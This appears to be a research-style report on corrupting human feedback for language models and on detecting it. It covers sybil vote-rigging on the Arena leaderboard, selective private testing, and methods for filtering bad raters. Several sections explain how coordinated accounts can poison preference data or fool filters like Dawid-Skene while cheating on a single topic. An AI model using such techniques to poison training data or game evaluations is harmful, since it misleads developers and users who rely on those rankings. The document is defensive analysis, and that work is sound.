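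An anonymous poster on an online forum claimed to have rigged Arena votes and profited from two betting markets, but the claim is unverified. The platform replied that attackers may not notice when it filters out their votes, but it apparently did not say that it had caught this poster's votes. Without the records of the accounts involved, outsiders can't tell whether the attack changed the ranking or the poster would have won the bets anyway.

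The platform, now called Arena and previously LMArena, was once a small academic project. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that it now claims tens of millions of visitors a month. As the number of honest votes grows, an attacker needs more votes to change the ranking, but the ranking also becomes more valuable to manipulate.

In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised new statistical methods and an optional login. The current rules don't mention vote fraud. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no removal of fraudulent votes between late April and 26 October 2026, although a site might not disclose such removals, to avoid helping attackers. LMArena also promised in the older policy to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but according to the current rules, Arena releases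 "a fraction of the data". Full vote records would help outsiders look for fraud, but they would also help attackers choose their votes, because the strongest of Min and colleagues' attacks requires such records.

Arena has corrected some errors that don't come from manipulation. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and in May it started to count these votes. It found that they favoured the model on the left of the screen, and added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for this bias. This was possible because Arena knows which model was on the left. It can't correct for rigged votes in the same way because it doesn't know which votes are rigged, so the formula counts a rigged preference for a model as evidence of that model's quality.

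### Selective testing by developers

Developers can also raise their rank when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena in April 2025 for letting some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get 1,000 votes, and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the highest score will by chance be on average about 22 points above their true level.

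Defences against sybil accounts can't prevent this, because nobody has voted fraudulently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls for rules for developers instead. According to The Decoder, these include keeping every tested version visible and limiting how many a company can submit at once.

Meta's public entry for Llama 4 caused a separate dispute because it was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's rules of late 2026 require developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release to the public. Developers can still test several versions in private, but Arena marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after its release. The new votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but developers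 can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best.

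## What raters' answers alone can reveal about them

Arena and the labelling firms have no record of which raters were honest, but several methods use the raters' answers to estimate whom to trust. These methods work well when raters are careless independently of one another, but poorly when raters agree with each other for the wrong reasons.

### Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary work. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call gold questions one of the most popular safeguards in paid online piecework. An attention check is cruder and tests only whether the rater is reading, for instance by telling them to press a particular button.

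Gold questions catch random clicking well. If a rater must get at least eight of ten two-option questions right, one who clicks at random passes only 5.5% of the time, while one who is right on 95% of such questions passes 98.8% of the time. But a rater who is right 80% of the time, which would be good on difficult comparisons, fails about a third of the time. Buyers therefore have a reason to use easy gold questions, which an unqualified rater or a chatbot can often answer too.

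A careful cheat can pass the check by working honestly on everything except the topic they want to influence. If that topic makes up 1% of the pairs and the buyer draws 20 gold questions at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them is about it. Even if one is, the cheat still gets 19 out of 20 right, which is an excellent record.

The checks are also open to attack. Checco and colleagues show that workers acting together can exploit the small size of the gold set, and Pei and Yue (2022) report that software can answer attention-check questions.

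Many preference pairs also have no answer that a buyer could know in advance, because the choice is a matter of taste. The method fails altogether with ordinary chatbot users because, as Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*, a company can't control what its users ask or make them rate the same thing twice.

### How much a majority vote can absorb

The alternative is to give each item to several raters and compare their answers. If five raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The table shows what happens when two of the five are replaced.

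| Panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest raters | 94.2% |
| Three honest raters and two who guess independently | 82.4% |
| Three honest raters and two accounts that guess but always match | 75.2% |
| Three honest raters and two who are always wrong | 51.2% |

The three honest raters are all right 51.2% of the time, exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, and only one is right 9.6% of the time. When two are right, the majority is right only if at least one guesser is, and when one is right, both guessers must be. If the guessers answer independently, the chances of this are 75% and 25%, so the probability that the majority is right is 0.512 + 0.384 × 0.75 + 0.096 × 0.25 = 0.824. If the guessers always give the same answer, both chances are 50% and the probability falls to 0.752.

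Each guesser is right half the time whether or not the guessers give matching answers, so their scores on gold questions would be the same. The extra loss of 7.2 points comes entirely from the coordination.

The three honest raters would do better alone, at 89.6%, than with either kind of guesser, but the buyer would have to know which two raters to ignore.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to find out. They were working on patients' medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the true answer to check them against. Their method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together:

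1. Make a first estimate of the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and count how often each rater gives each response when the answer is A and when it is B.
3. Estimate the answers again, this time giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step can overrule a majority. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and chooses A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. If A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone answers, the first rater's choice gives odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19 for A, and the other two choices together give odds of (0.60/0.40)² = 2.25 for B. Dividing 19 by 2.25 gives odds of 8.4 to 1 for A, or a probability of 89%.

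Keeping separate error rates for each answer helps the method identify raters whose answers carry no information. If 90% of the items are safe, a rater who labels everything "safe" is right 90% of the time. But this rater says "safe" just as often when the item is unsafe, so the method gives the response no weight. It does the same for a rater who always presses the left-hand button. A rater who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, which makes their answers useful evidence.

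With enough shared items, the method would estimate that the two independent guessers in the panel are right only half the time, and the accuracy of its answers would return to 89.6%. It needs raters to label some of the same items. Ilagan applied a method of this family, borrowed from the marking of student essays, and gave each utterance to five of 50 users. Each user therefore labelled about 20 utterances, roughly five times as many as a rival method would have needed. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), the procedure can also settle on estimates that are the best among similar ones but not the best overall, so a bad starting point can lead to a bad result.

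Its main weakness is that it assumes raters' errors are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states formally. Sybil accounts break this assumption because a single operator coordinates their answers.

### Harsh and lenient raters

Educational testing has a related method for scores, as opposed to choices. An examiner who marks harshly isn't careless, but a student who happens to get that examiner suffers for it. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two effects. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, it takes this form:

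log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

Suppose a rater of average severity has log-odds of 1.386 of choosing "good" over "fair", which is odds of 4 to 1. A rater whose severity is 1.386 higher has even odds. Because the thresholds differ between raters, the model can also be used to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

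Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this approach to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI collected from 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several models and human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the sources, and they single out this rater for closer examination.

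On raw scores, T5 ranked first among the models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback beat both T5 and the summaries written by people.

The study has no independent measure of quality, so it cannot show whether the new ranking is more accurate. The authors also could not estimate a version of the model that included the source as a factor, so they fitted the model to each source separately. Comparisons between sources therefore depend on 19 separate scales matching. Many summaries also had scores from only one rater.

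Severity is also relative to the other raters. Most of the 15 raters gave the top score of 7 very often, either because the summaries were good or, as the authors suggest, because the raters couldn't tell the levels apart. The three severe raters did not. They may have been too harsh or may have read more closely than the others, and the model can't distinguish between these explanations.

Severity matters much less for preference pairs, because a rater who takes two points off every response will still prefer the same response in each pair.

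### When the coordinated group looks reliable

All of these methods judge raters against one another. The table shows the effect of this when three of five accounts follow a common plan and always give the same answers. Each column is a preference pair.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Really right | Scored as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | A | B | A | B | A | B | | |
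| First honest rater | A | B | A | B | A | A | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Second honest rater | A | B | B | B | A | B | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Each coordinated account | B | A | A | B | B | A | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The majority answer is always the group's answer, so the first pass of the Dawid-Skene method gives the group a perfect score. The next pass gives the group's answers even more weight. The first honest rater appears to be guessing, and the method reverses the second honest rater's answers.

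A group can get the highest accuracy estimates this way without being a majority. In the panel of three honest raters and two matching guessers, each honest rater agrees with the majority on 76% of items and each matching account on 74%, so the honest raters begin slightly ahead. But when the method is worked through on a large set of items, the pair overtakes them by the third round. The estimated accuracies settle at 100% for the pair and 50% for the honest raters. The resulting answers are right half the time, whereas a plain majority vote would be right 75.2% of the time.

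This follows from assuming that the accounts are independent. Two independent guessers would disagree on half of the items. The pair never disagrees, and if the accounts are independent, that is possible only if both are nearly always right.

A platform can look for pairs of accounts that give the same answers. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, and the chance that they agree on 50 items in a row is about 1 in 240 million, so exact copying is easy to find. However, honest raters also agree almost every time on easy items, and a careful group can have each account depart from the plan at random on some items. If each account departs on 10% of items, two accounts agree on 82% of them, as two good raters might.

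Disagreement with the majority is equally hard to interpret. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 people judge whether Reddit posts from six communities, such as veterans and mothers, showed distress. Raters who belonged to a post's community, and knew where it came from, had 18% higher odds of agreeing with that community's overall judgment than outsiders who didn't know. If outsiders agreed 70% of the time, these members would agree about 73% of the time. The difference is small, but in a pool made up mostly of outsiders, judging raters by their agreement with the majority would penalize the people who understood the posts best.

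### Filtering trolls from chatbot feedback

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test of such filters for chatbots. The team, at Meta, wanted to teach a chatbot which remarks are offensive by using labels from the public, some of which would be deliberately false. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Only one user labeled each message, so a method like Dawid and Skene's, which compares different raters' answers about the same item, could not be used.

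The messages were real ones written by crowd workers, and 10% were unsafe. Half were ordinary. For the other half, the workers had deliberately written messages that were hard to classify, such as insults without any rude words. In each test, half of the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were trolls of one kind:

- **Standard trolls** reversed 80% of their labels.
- **Master trolls** did the same, but on the difficult messages.
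- **Lazy trolls** put random labels on 80% of their messages.
- **Safe trolls** called everything safe, and **unsafe trolls** called everything unsafe.
- **Gaslight trolls** supplied only difficult unsafe messages and called them all safe.

Most of the filters used cross-validation. Ju and colleagues split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels on that part. When the prediction and the label disagreed, one filter removed the example and another reversed its label. A different method, soft bootstrapping, kept every example but trained on a mixture of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction.

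Three other filters also used the rest of the user's record. The first removed all data from users who disagreed with the classifier too often. The second did the same, then removed suspect examples from the remaining users. The third, called Soft PURR, gave each example a score that combined its plausibility with the average for the user's other examples. If the classifier gives a label a 60% chance of being right, but the same user's other labels average 20%, the score is 40% with equal weights.

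After each kind of filtering, Ju and colleagues trained a final classifier on about 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The table gives its error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | No trolls | Standard | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
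| Reverse suspect labels | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Remove suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove suspect users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Combined score (Soft PURR) | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
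| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Removing suspect users and then suspect examples was best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the gaslight trolls. A user who lies about one message usually lies about others, so a user's record helps to settle doubtful cases. But removing users alone did worse than removing examples against standard trolls, because these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly.

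The filters also discarded a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, the best filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not troll examples. With only 200 messages and ten runs per result (five for the two "soft" methods), differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Against gaslight trolls, no method beat training on all the data, and most did much worse. Only these trolls supplied difficult unsafe messages, so the data had no correctly labelled examples of that kind to offset theirs. It is hard to explain why the filter that removed whole users had the highest final error rate in the table, since it removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and nothing else.

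Of the simulated users, the gaslight trolls most resemble a coordinated group. They all follow the same plan, on a subject where they supply all the evidence. The planted stories about the invented "wag" worked for the same reason.

Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers had rated 31% of the public's messages as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages, Soft PURR identified the bad ones better than a filter that assessed each message separately. This supports using a person's whole record, but the users had not labelled anything, so the experiment tested the detection of bad messages, not bad ratings. The experiment also relied on outside evidence. An existing safety classifier scored the messages, and three crowd workers judged each one, after the team had discarded the work of anyone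 who failed a gold question.

### Why helpers must outnumber and out-agree the trolls

Ilagan objects that filters of this kind depend on having many helpers who agree with each other, so a coordinated attack could overwhelm them. The figures from the test with standard trolls support his objection. Half of the users reversed 80% of their labels, which left 60% of all labels correct, so the classifier could still learn the right pattern. If more than 62.5% of the users had been such trolls, most labels would have been wrong, and the filter would have begun to remove the helpers. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to run the comparison, and Ju and colleagues tested no mixture with more than half trolls.

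His own method has to assume instead that most utterances are safe. As he puts it, "trust has to be put somewhere".

The condition also has to hold on each topic separately, because a group can supply few of the labels overall but half of those on one brand. Its accounts may label everything else accurately, so a single score computed from all of a user's labels won't reveal them.

### Estimating how much effort users make

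Ordinary users seldom rate the same responses as one another, which rules out most comparisons between raters. Cai and Li's solution is to show each user responses from two different models, one of which is known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often than careless ones. If attentive people prefer it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

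1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user (η = 1) chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and one who clicks at random 50%. The calculation doesn't use the prompts or the responses.

Estimating a user's attentiveness, η, requires a value for μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. The votes fit both explanations equally well. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples, a small amount of outside evidence that can then be used for every user.

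A test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points in four main comparisons. When both responses came from the same model, filtering had no effect on the win rate, because attentive and careless users then choose each side equally often.

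No real users took part. The method would probably catch random clickers, who are common and easy to describe. But it would give a high score to someone who copied a good chatbot, or who voted honestly on every subject but one. A person who sincerely preferred the weaker model's style would look careless.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters read carefully and still misreport, because they want the finished model to suit them. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can do better by lying about their preferences, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLHF could have this property.

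Averaging raters' answers lets one person shift the result by exaggerating. For example, five people might each give a number for how formal a chatbot should be. If four want 4 and one wants 6, the average of their honest answers is 4.4. If the fifth person says 14 instead, the average becomes the 6 they wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent RLHF methods for people with different preferences are open to manipulation, and that with one of them a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, really cares about.

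They also prove that full protection can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible average. For a group the size of OpenAI's 40 contractors, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two outcomes. Following one rater gives terrible results if everyone else disagrees with that rater, as does choosing between two outcomes that nobody wants. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

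They compromise by using the median. In the example above, the median is 4 whether the fifth person says 6 or 14. The method fits a separate reward model to each rater's choices, takes the median of the raters' values for each feature, and picks the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. Raters can still benefit from lying, but the limit on that benefit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels halve it.

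The guarantees hold only under strong assumptions. Each reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the model must be able to change any feature without affecting the others, for instance by making its answers friendlier without making them longer. Each rater must also label enough varied examples. One part of the bound on lost quality grows in proportion to the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must provide four times as many labels to keep that part constant.

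A median also doesn't protect against a majority. Three of the five people, acting together, can set it to any value they choose, and so can one person with three of the five accounts.

### What has to come from outside the answers

Verified identity would limit each person to one vote. In the panel of three honest raters and two matching guessers, counting the pair as one voter and breaking ties with a coin toss raises the majority's accuracy from 75.2% to 82.4%, which recovers all the accuracy lost to the coordination. Verification doesn't show that the remaining voter is guessing, and it fails if someone rents out their verified account.

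Trusted items could show that the two raters are guessing, and removing those raters would raise the accuracy to 89.6%. Trusted items can also show which of two opposed groups is honest. Ilagan's assumption that most items are safe has no equivalent for preference pairs if the platform shuffles the responses, because the better response is then on the left as often as on the right. Suppose a method's inferred answers are 90% right, or 10% right if it has mistaken the trolls for the helpers. Checking the answers against five trusted items is enough to tell which is the case 99% of the time.

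However, five trusted items are too few to protect an individual topic. If a topic makes up 1% of the pairs, a buyer who picks trusted items at random needs 299 of them for a 95% chance of including even one on that topic. A buyer who knows which topics are at risk can write questions about them, but an attacker may choose a topic the buyer hasn't considered.

Another judge can rate every item, including those on topics nobody thought to test. Its usefulness depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the bad raters. If an independent judge that is right 80% of the time joins the panel with the matching pair, and a coin toss again breaks ties, the majority's accuracy rises from 75.2% to 80%. If the new judge instead gives the same answers as the pair, accuracy falls to 62.6%. This might happen when the accounts copy a chatbot and the judge is a similar model.

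## Automated graders as a check on human labels

Programs that mark essays learn from essays already marked by people, some of whom are stricter than others. Developers therefore give each training essay to several human graders, use a statistical model to estimate how strict each grader is, and work out one final score per essay before training the program. Ilagan proposed cleaning chatbot feedback in the same way, with users in place of graders and "safe" or "unsafe" labels in place of marks.

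He wanted to avoid two weaknesses of cross-validation. Coordinated trolls can overwhelm it, and it is expensive because it requires training a language model just to clean the data.

Ilagan's model sorts the utterances into two clusters and estimates, for each user, the probability of labelling an utterance "safe" in each cluster. Suppose a user labels 91% of the first cluster safe and 86% of the second unsafe. This user is a helper if the first cluster contains the safe utterances, and a troll if the second does. The labels fit both readings, so Ilagan had to assume that most utterances are safe.

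Ilagan compared the model with a majority vote, using 50 simulated users. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the model always did better than the vote. When 90% of the users instead labeled 95% of their utterances at random, the model sometimes did worse than the vote.

The number of users per utterance helps to explain the difference. When five users are drawn for each utterance from a pool that includes 45 trolls, about 58% of utterances have no helper among their users. A troll who nearly always reverses the label still provides evidence about those utterances, but one who labels 95% of utterances at random is right 52.5% of the time and provides almost no evidence.

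The model also needs at least twice as many utterances as users, and it can't include anyone who gives every utterance the same label. The platform can delete those users, but a serious attack might leave too few users to fit the model.

The simulated trolls were also less coordinated than they appear, because each corrupted labels independently. They agreed with one another only because nearly all their labels were wrong. Accounts that copy arbitrary answers from one operator would violate the model's assumption of independence, as the two matching guessers did with the Dawid-Skene method.

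Although this proposal came from essay scoring, it doesn't use an automated grader to check the labels. The label-cleaning model's input includes which user gave which label, but not the utterance. The classifier that does take the utterance as input is trained afterwards on the cleaned labels. A grader that evaluated the responses before training could provide evidence outside the account holders' control.

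### Replacing raters or offsetting them

An automated grader can replace human raters entirely by choosing between the responses itself, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Sybil accounts then have no ratings to corrupt, but nobody corrects the grader's mistakes about what people want. The alternative is to keep the human ratings and use the grader to find or outweigh the bad ones.

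Replacing human raters with a language model worsens results more on some tasks than on others. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained some models on GPT-4o's labels and others on human labels, then had another language model compare each with the starting model. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of comparisons, making it no better than the starting model, while the one trained on human labels won 55.7%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were much closer, at 59.2% and 60.2%.

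Another argument is that some human ratings will always be necessary. In a post about their work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe people as the definitive source of information about human values. A commenter objected that an AI able to predict a review committee's verdict would make the meeting unnecessary. The authors replied that somebody would still have to check the predictions against human judgment. The reply is convincing, but it only shows that developers need enough trustworthy human ratings to test the grader, which could be far fewer than they now buy. It is also less convincing for questions of fact, where people's opinions don't determine the answer.

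### Reviewing the disagreements

The simplest way to offset bad ratings is to compare them with the grader's choices and send the disagreements to an expert. Suppose the human labels are 75% right, the grader is 80% right, and their errors are independent. For every 10,000 pairs, the expected results are:

| | Grader right | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label right** | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| **Human label wrong** | 2,000 | 500 |

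The human labels and the automated grader disagree on 3,500 of the 10,000 pairs, and the human label is wrong in 2,000 of these, or 57%. If an expert settles all the disagreements correctly, the only wrong labels left are the 500 on which the human and the grader were both wrong. The error rate falls from 25% to 5%, and the expert reads about a third of the data. An expert who is right only 90% of the time would leave 8.5% of the labels wrong.

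A buyer who can't afford the expert could discard every disagreement, but this leaves 6,500 pairs, of which 7.7% are mislabelled, and loses many of the harder cases. Taking the grader's answer whenever it disagrees with the human rater is the same as using the grader's labels throughout, which gives an error rate of 20% and makes no use of the human ratings.

The comparison can also help identify individual unreliable raters. A careful rater who is right 85% of the time would disagree with this grader on 29% of pairs, while one who clicks at random would disagree on 50%. Flagging everyone with more than 40 disagreements over 100 pairs would miss about 3% of random clickers and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of these careful raters. It would also flag honest people with unusual tastes and miss anyone who copies a chatbot that resembles the grader.

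The grader can also catch coordinated raters who cheat on only one subject. If they always pick the worse response on that subject, the grader disagrees with them on 80% of those pairs, however accurately they label other subjects. But the expert never sees pairs on which the rater and grader make the same mistake, so the 5% in this example depends on their errors being independent.

### Filtering with a committee of reward models

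In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of automated graders, without an expert. They took eight reward models that scored well on a public benchmark and counted how many preferred the response the original rater had chosen in the HH-RLHF data.

| Reward models that agreed with the rater | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
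|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The claim that over a quarter of the dataset is unreliable comes from the first two rows, which add up to about 26% of it. To find out why, the researchers had three people re-examine 40 pairs from each group. Unlike the original raters, these people could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

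Some labels in the group that no reward model supported were plainly wrong. One user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a suggestion to ask the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues looked at the pairs in this group where most of the three people also opposed the original label, and attributed 64% of them to clear mistakes by the rater. They later describe this figure as the share of all human mistakes that fall in the group, but their table doesn't support that.

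In many other pairs, neither response was good. Both might give harmful advice, for instance on how to cheat in exams, and a rater forced to choose could only pick arbitrarily. Such pairs were common among the harmlessness pairs with partial agreement, so a low count of supporting reward models there is weak evidence of whether the rater was careful.

The cleaning method reverses labels that none of the eight models agrees with. It removes harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models agree with, which are about 8% of the dataset by the table's proportions. It keeps everything else, on the grounds that much of the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste.

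Yeh and colleagues then trained one version of Llama-3-8B, an open model, on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers to 100 prompts, and the version trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. This was the best result among the cleaning methods they tried, including filters that relied on a single reward model or on GPT-4o. With three other training methods, it won or tied 71% to 73% of the time.

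These results suggest that the cleaning helped, but the measure counts ties as successes, which inflates it. GPT-4o may also favor the same responses as the reward models, because developers often train those models on data such as UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4. The paper reports that the model's accuracy in predicting test labels rose from 72% to 83%. However, each version had its own test set, and the cleaned one would be easier to predict because the cleaning reverses or removes labels that conflict with reward models.

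The method would probably catch blatant errors by inattentive raters. Coordinated raters who promote a brand are harder to catch if the two responses are otherwise about equally good. The reward models would then tend to disagree about which response is better, so the filter would usually keep the label.

Yeh and colleagues also suggest using the committee more cautiously, by having raters recheck any label that all eight models contradict. On 100,000 pairs with the same proportions as HH-RLHF, raters would recheck 7,110 labels. This would preserve some of the honest minority opinions that automatic reversal overturns, provided that the original rater, or a better one, rechecks them honestly.

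### Curation by people and models together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project at the company Skywork AI. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used people and models together to select 26 million for training.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked a small set of "gold" labels under strict rules, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs for the next round, but only two for a pair it got right with 80% confidence. The language models labelled these new pairs when given similar examples with human labels.

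The second stage was automated. If the first stage's reward model preferred the same response as a pair's existing label, the pair could pass without a new label. Otherwise, language models labeled it again. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the pairs further. The team also tried reversing the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and adding them back.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding the reversed pairs raised the new model's average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong.

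To find out what had helped, Liu and colleagues varied the first round of curation. Filtering by language models alone improved the reward model's average by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. That seems to be a strong argument for human raters, but a separate test shows how much depended on the way they worked:

| What the human raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
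| No human curation (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI tools and the full rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Raters who saw only the conversation and the responses, as in ordinary preference collection, added 0.4 points. This gain could be due to chance, because the same raters worked on a different set of pairs under each of the three conditions, and reward models trained on these sets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points. The full procedure added 3.2 points, which chance is less likely to explain. This larger gain shows the value of having raters check facts and run code, which costs much more than having them choose quickly between two responses.

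Skywork's rules allowed raters to consult chatbots but not to let the chatbots decide. Some of OpenAI's contractors broke a similar rule. If Skywork's raters did the same, part of the supposedly human evidence came from language models. The design also gives the gold labels great influence. If a coordinated group mislabelled one topic in the gold set, the language models would receive its labels as examples and the gold reward model would learn them. The second stage would then favour pairs that agreed with the group.

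### Graders that review raters' written work

Raters also write example answers for models to learn from, and labelling firms pay more experienced workers to check the answers. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could do this checking on Meta's internal labelling platform.

The automated grader receives the task, the rater's answer and a list of criteria. It grades the answer on each criterion, and the system combines the grades into a weighted score. For example, an answer might get 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness, with weights of 30%, 30% and 40%. Its score is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%. If that is below the project's threshold, the rater has to redo the answer, and it stays out of the training data until it passes.

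In the trial, Llama 3 70B graded 397 written answers to questions about images on four criteria. Seventeen researchers saw its grades and said whether they agreed. They agreed with all four grades for 79.55% of the answers. Agreement on single criteria ranged from 83% for comprehensiveness to 92% for grammar and for following instructions.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers rated most of the answers "Good". For comprehensiveness, they rated about 81% "Good", so a grader that approved every answer would have agreed with them nearly as often as the model did (83%). On the other three criteria, they rated between 91% and 96% of the answers "Good", and approving every answer would on average have matched them slightly more often than the model did. The researchers had also seen the model's grades before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

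A better measure would be the share of bad answers that the grader catches. Wang and colleagues recognise this and warn that the grader may miss poor work, although many of the researchers found it too harsh. The criteria they tested also have little to do with fraud. An answer that a rater copied from a chatbot would probably score well on grammar, tone and completeness.

In two other trials, the model helped raters as they worked. In one, it suggested labels for social media comments, which cut the time per item by 12% and barely changed accuracy (96.5% compared with 96.3%). In the other, it drafted answers to questions about images. Raters given a draft wrote 39% more words and took 23% longer, and some copied the model's false statements. On questions about what was happening in a scene, auditors judged the unaided answers more honest in 47% of comparisons and the aided ones more honest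 in 13%. A grader can therefore add errors to human work if raters see its output before they answer.

### Sending each item to a person or a grader

Another design uses the grader where it is reliable and people elsewhere. Xu and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to score the same pairs.
3. A program sorts the pairs by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's label. It reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly.
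4. People relabel some of the remaining doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the machine labels that look safest. The cycle then starts again from the scoring.

On a test set from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's choices were 74.7% accurate. After several cycles, with people labelling only 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, with people labelling 7% of the pairs, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. When Xu and colleagues ran five cycles without any human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the improvement came from the human labels rather than from repeated machine filtering.

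Choosing which pairs people labelled also improved the results. A language model trained on the final HH-RLHF labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 52.5% when people had labelled the same number of pairs chosen at random. The targeted method also beat full human labelling, which gave a 55.7% win rate, perhaps because targeting avoided some of the errors in the human labels.

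However, the reported accuracy on HH-RLHF is surprisingly high, given that the model Yeh and colleagues trained on the original data predicted only 72% of the original test labels. The labels Xu and colleagues treated as human judgments may therefore be cleaner than those Anthropic released, and a buyer with ordinary raters might see a smaller gain.

The method assumes that the people who label the doubtful pairs are trustworthy. If sybil accounts supply a fifth of the human labels, they control only 1.2% of the whole dataset. But those labels are on the pairs where the machine's labels are least certain, and some of the tests repeated each human label four times in training.

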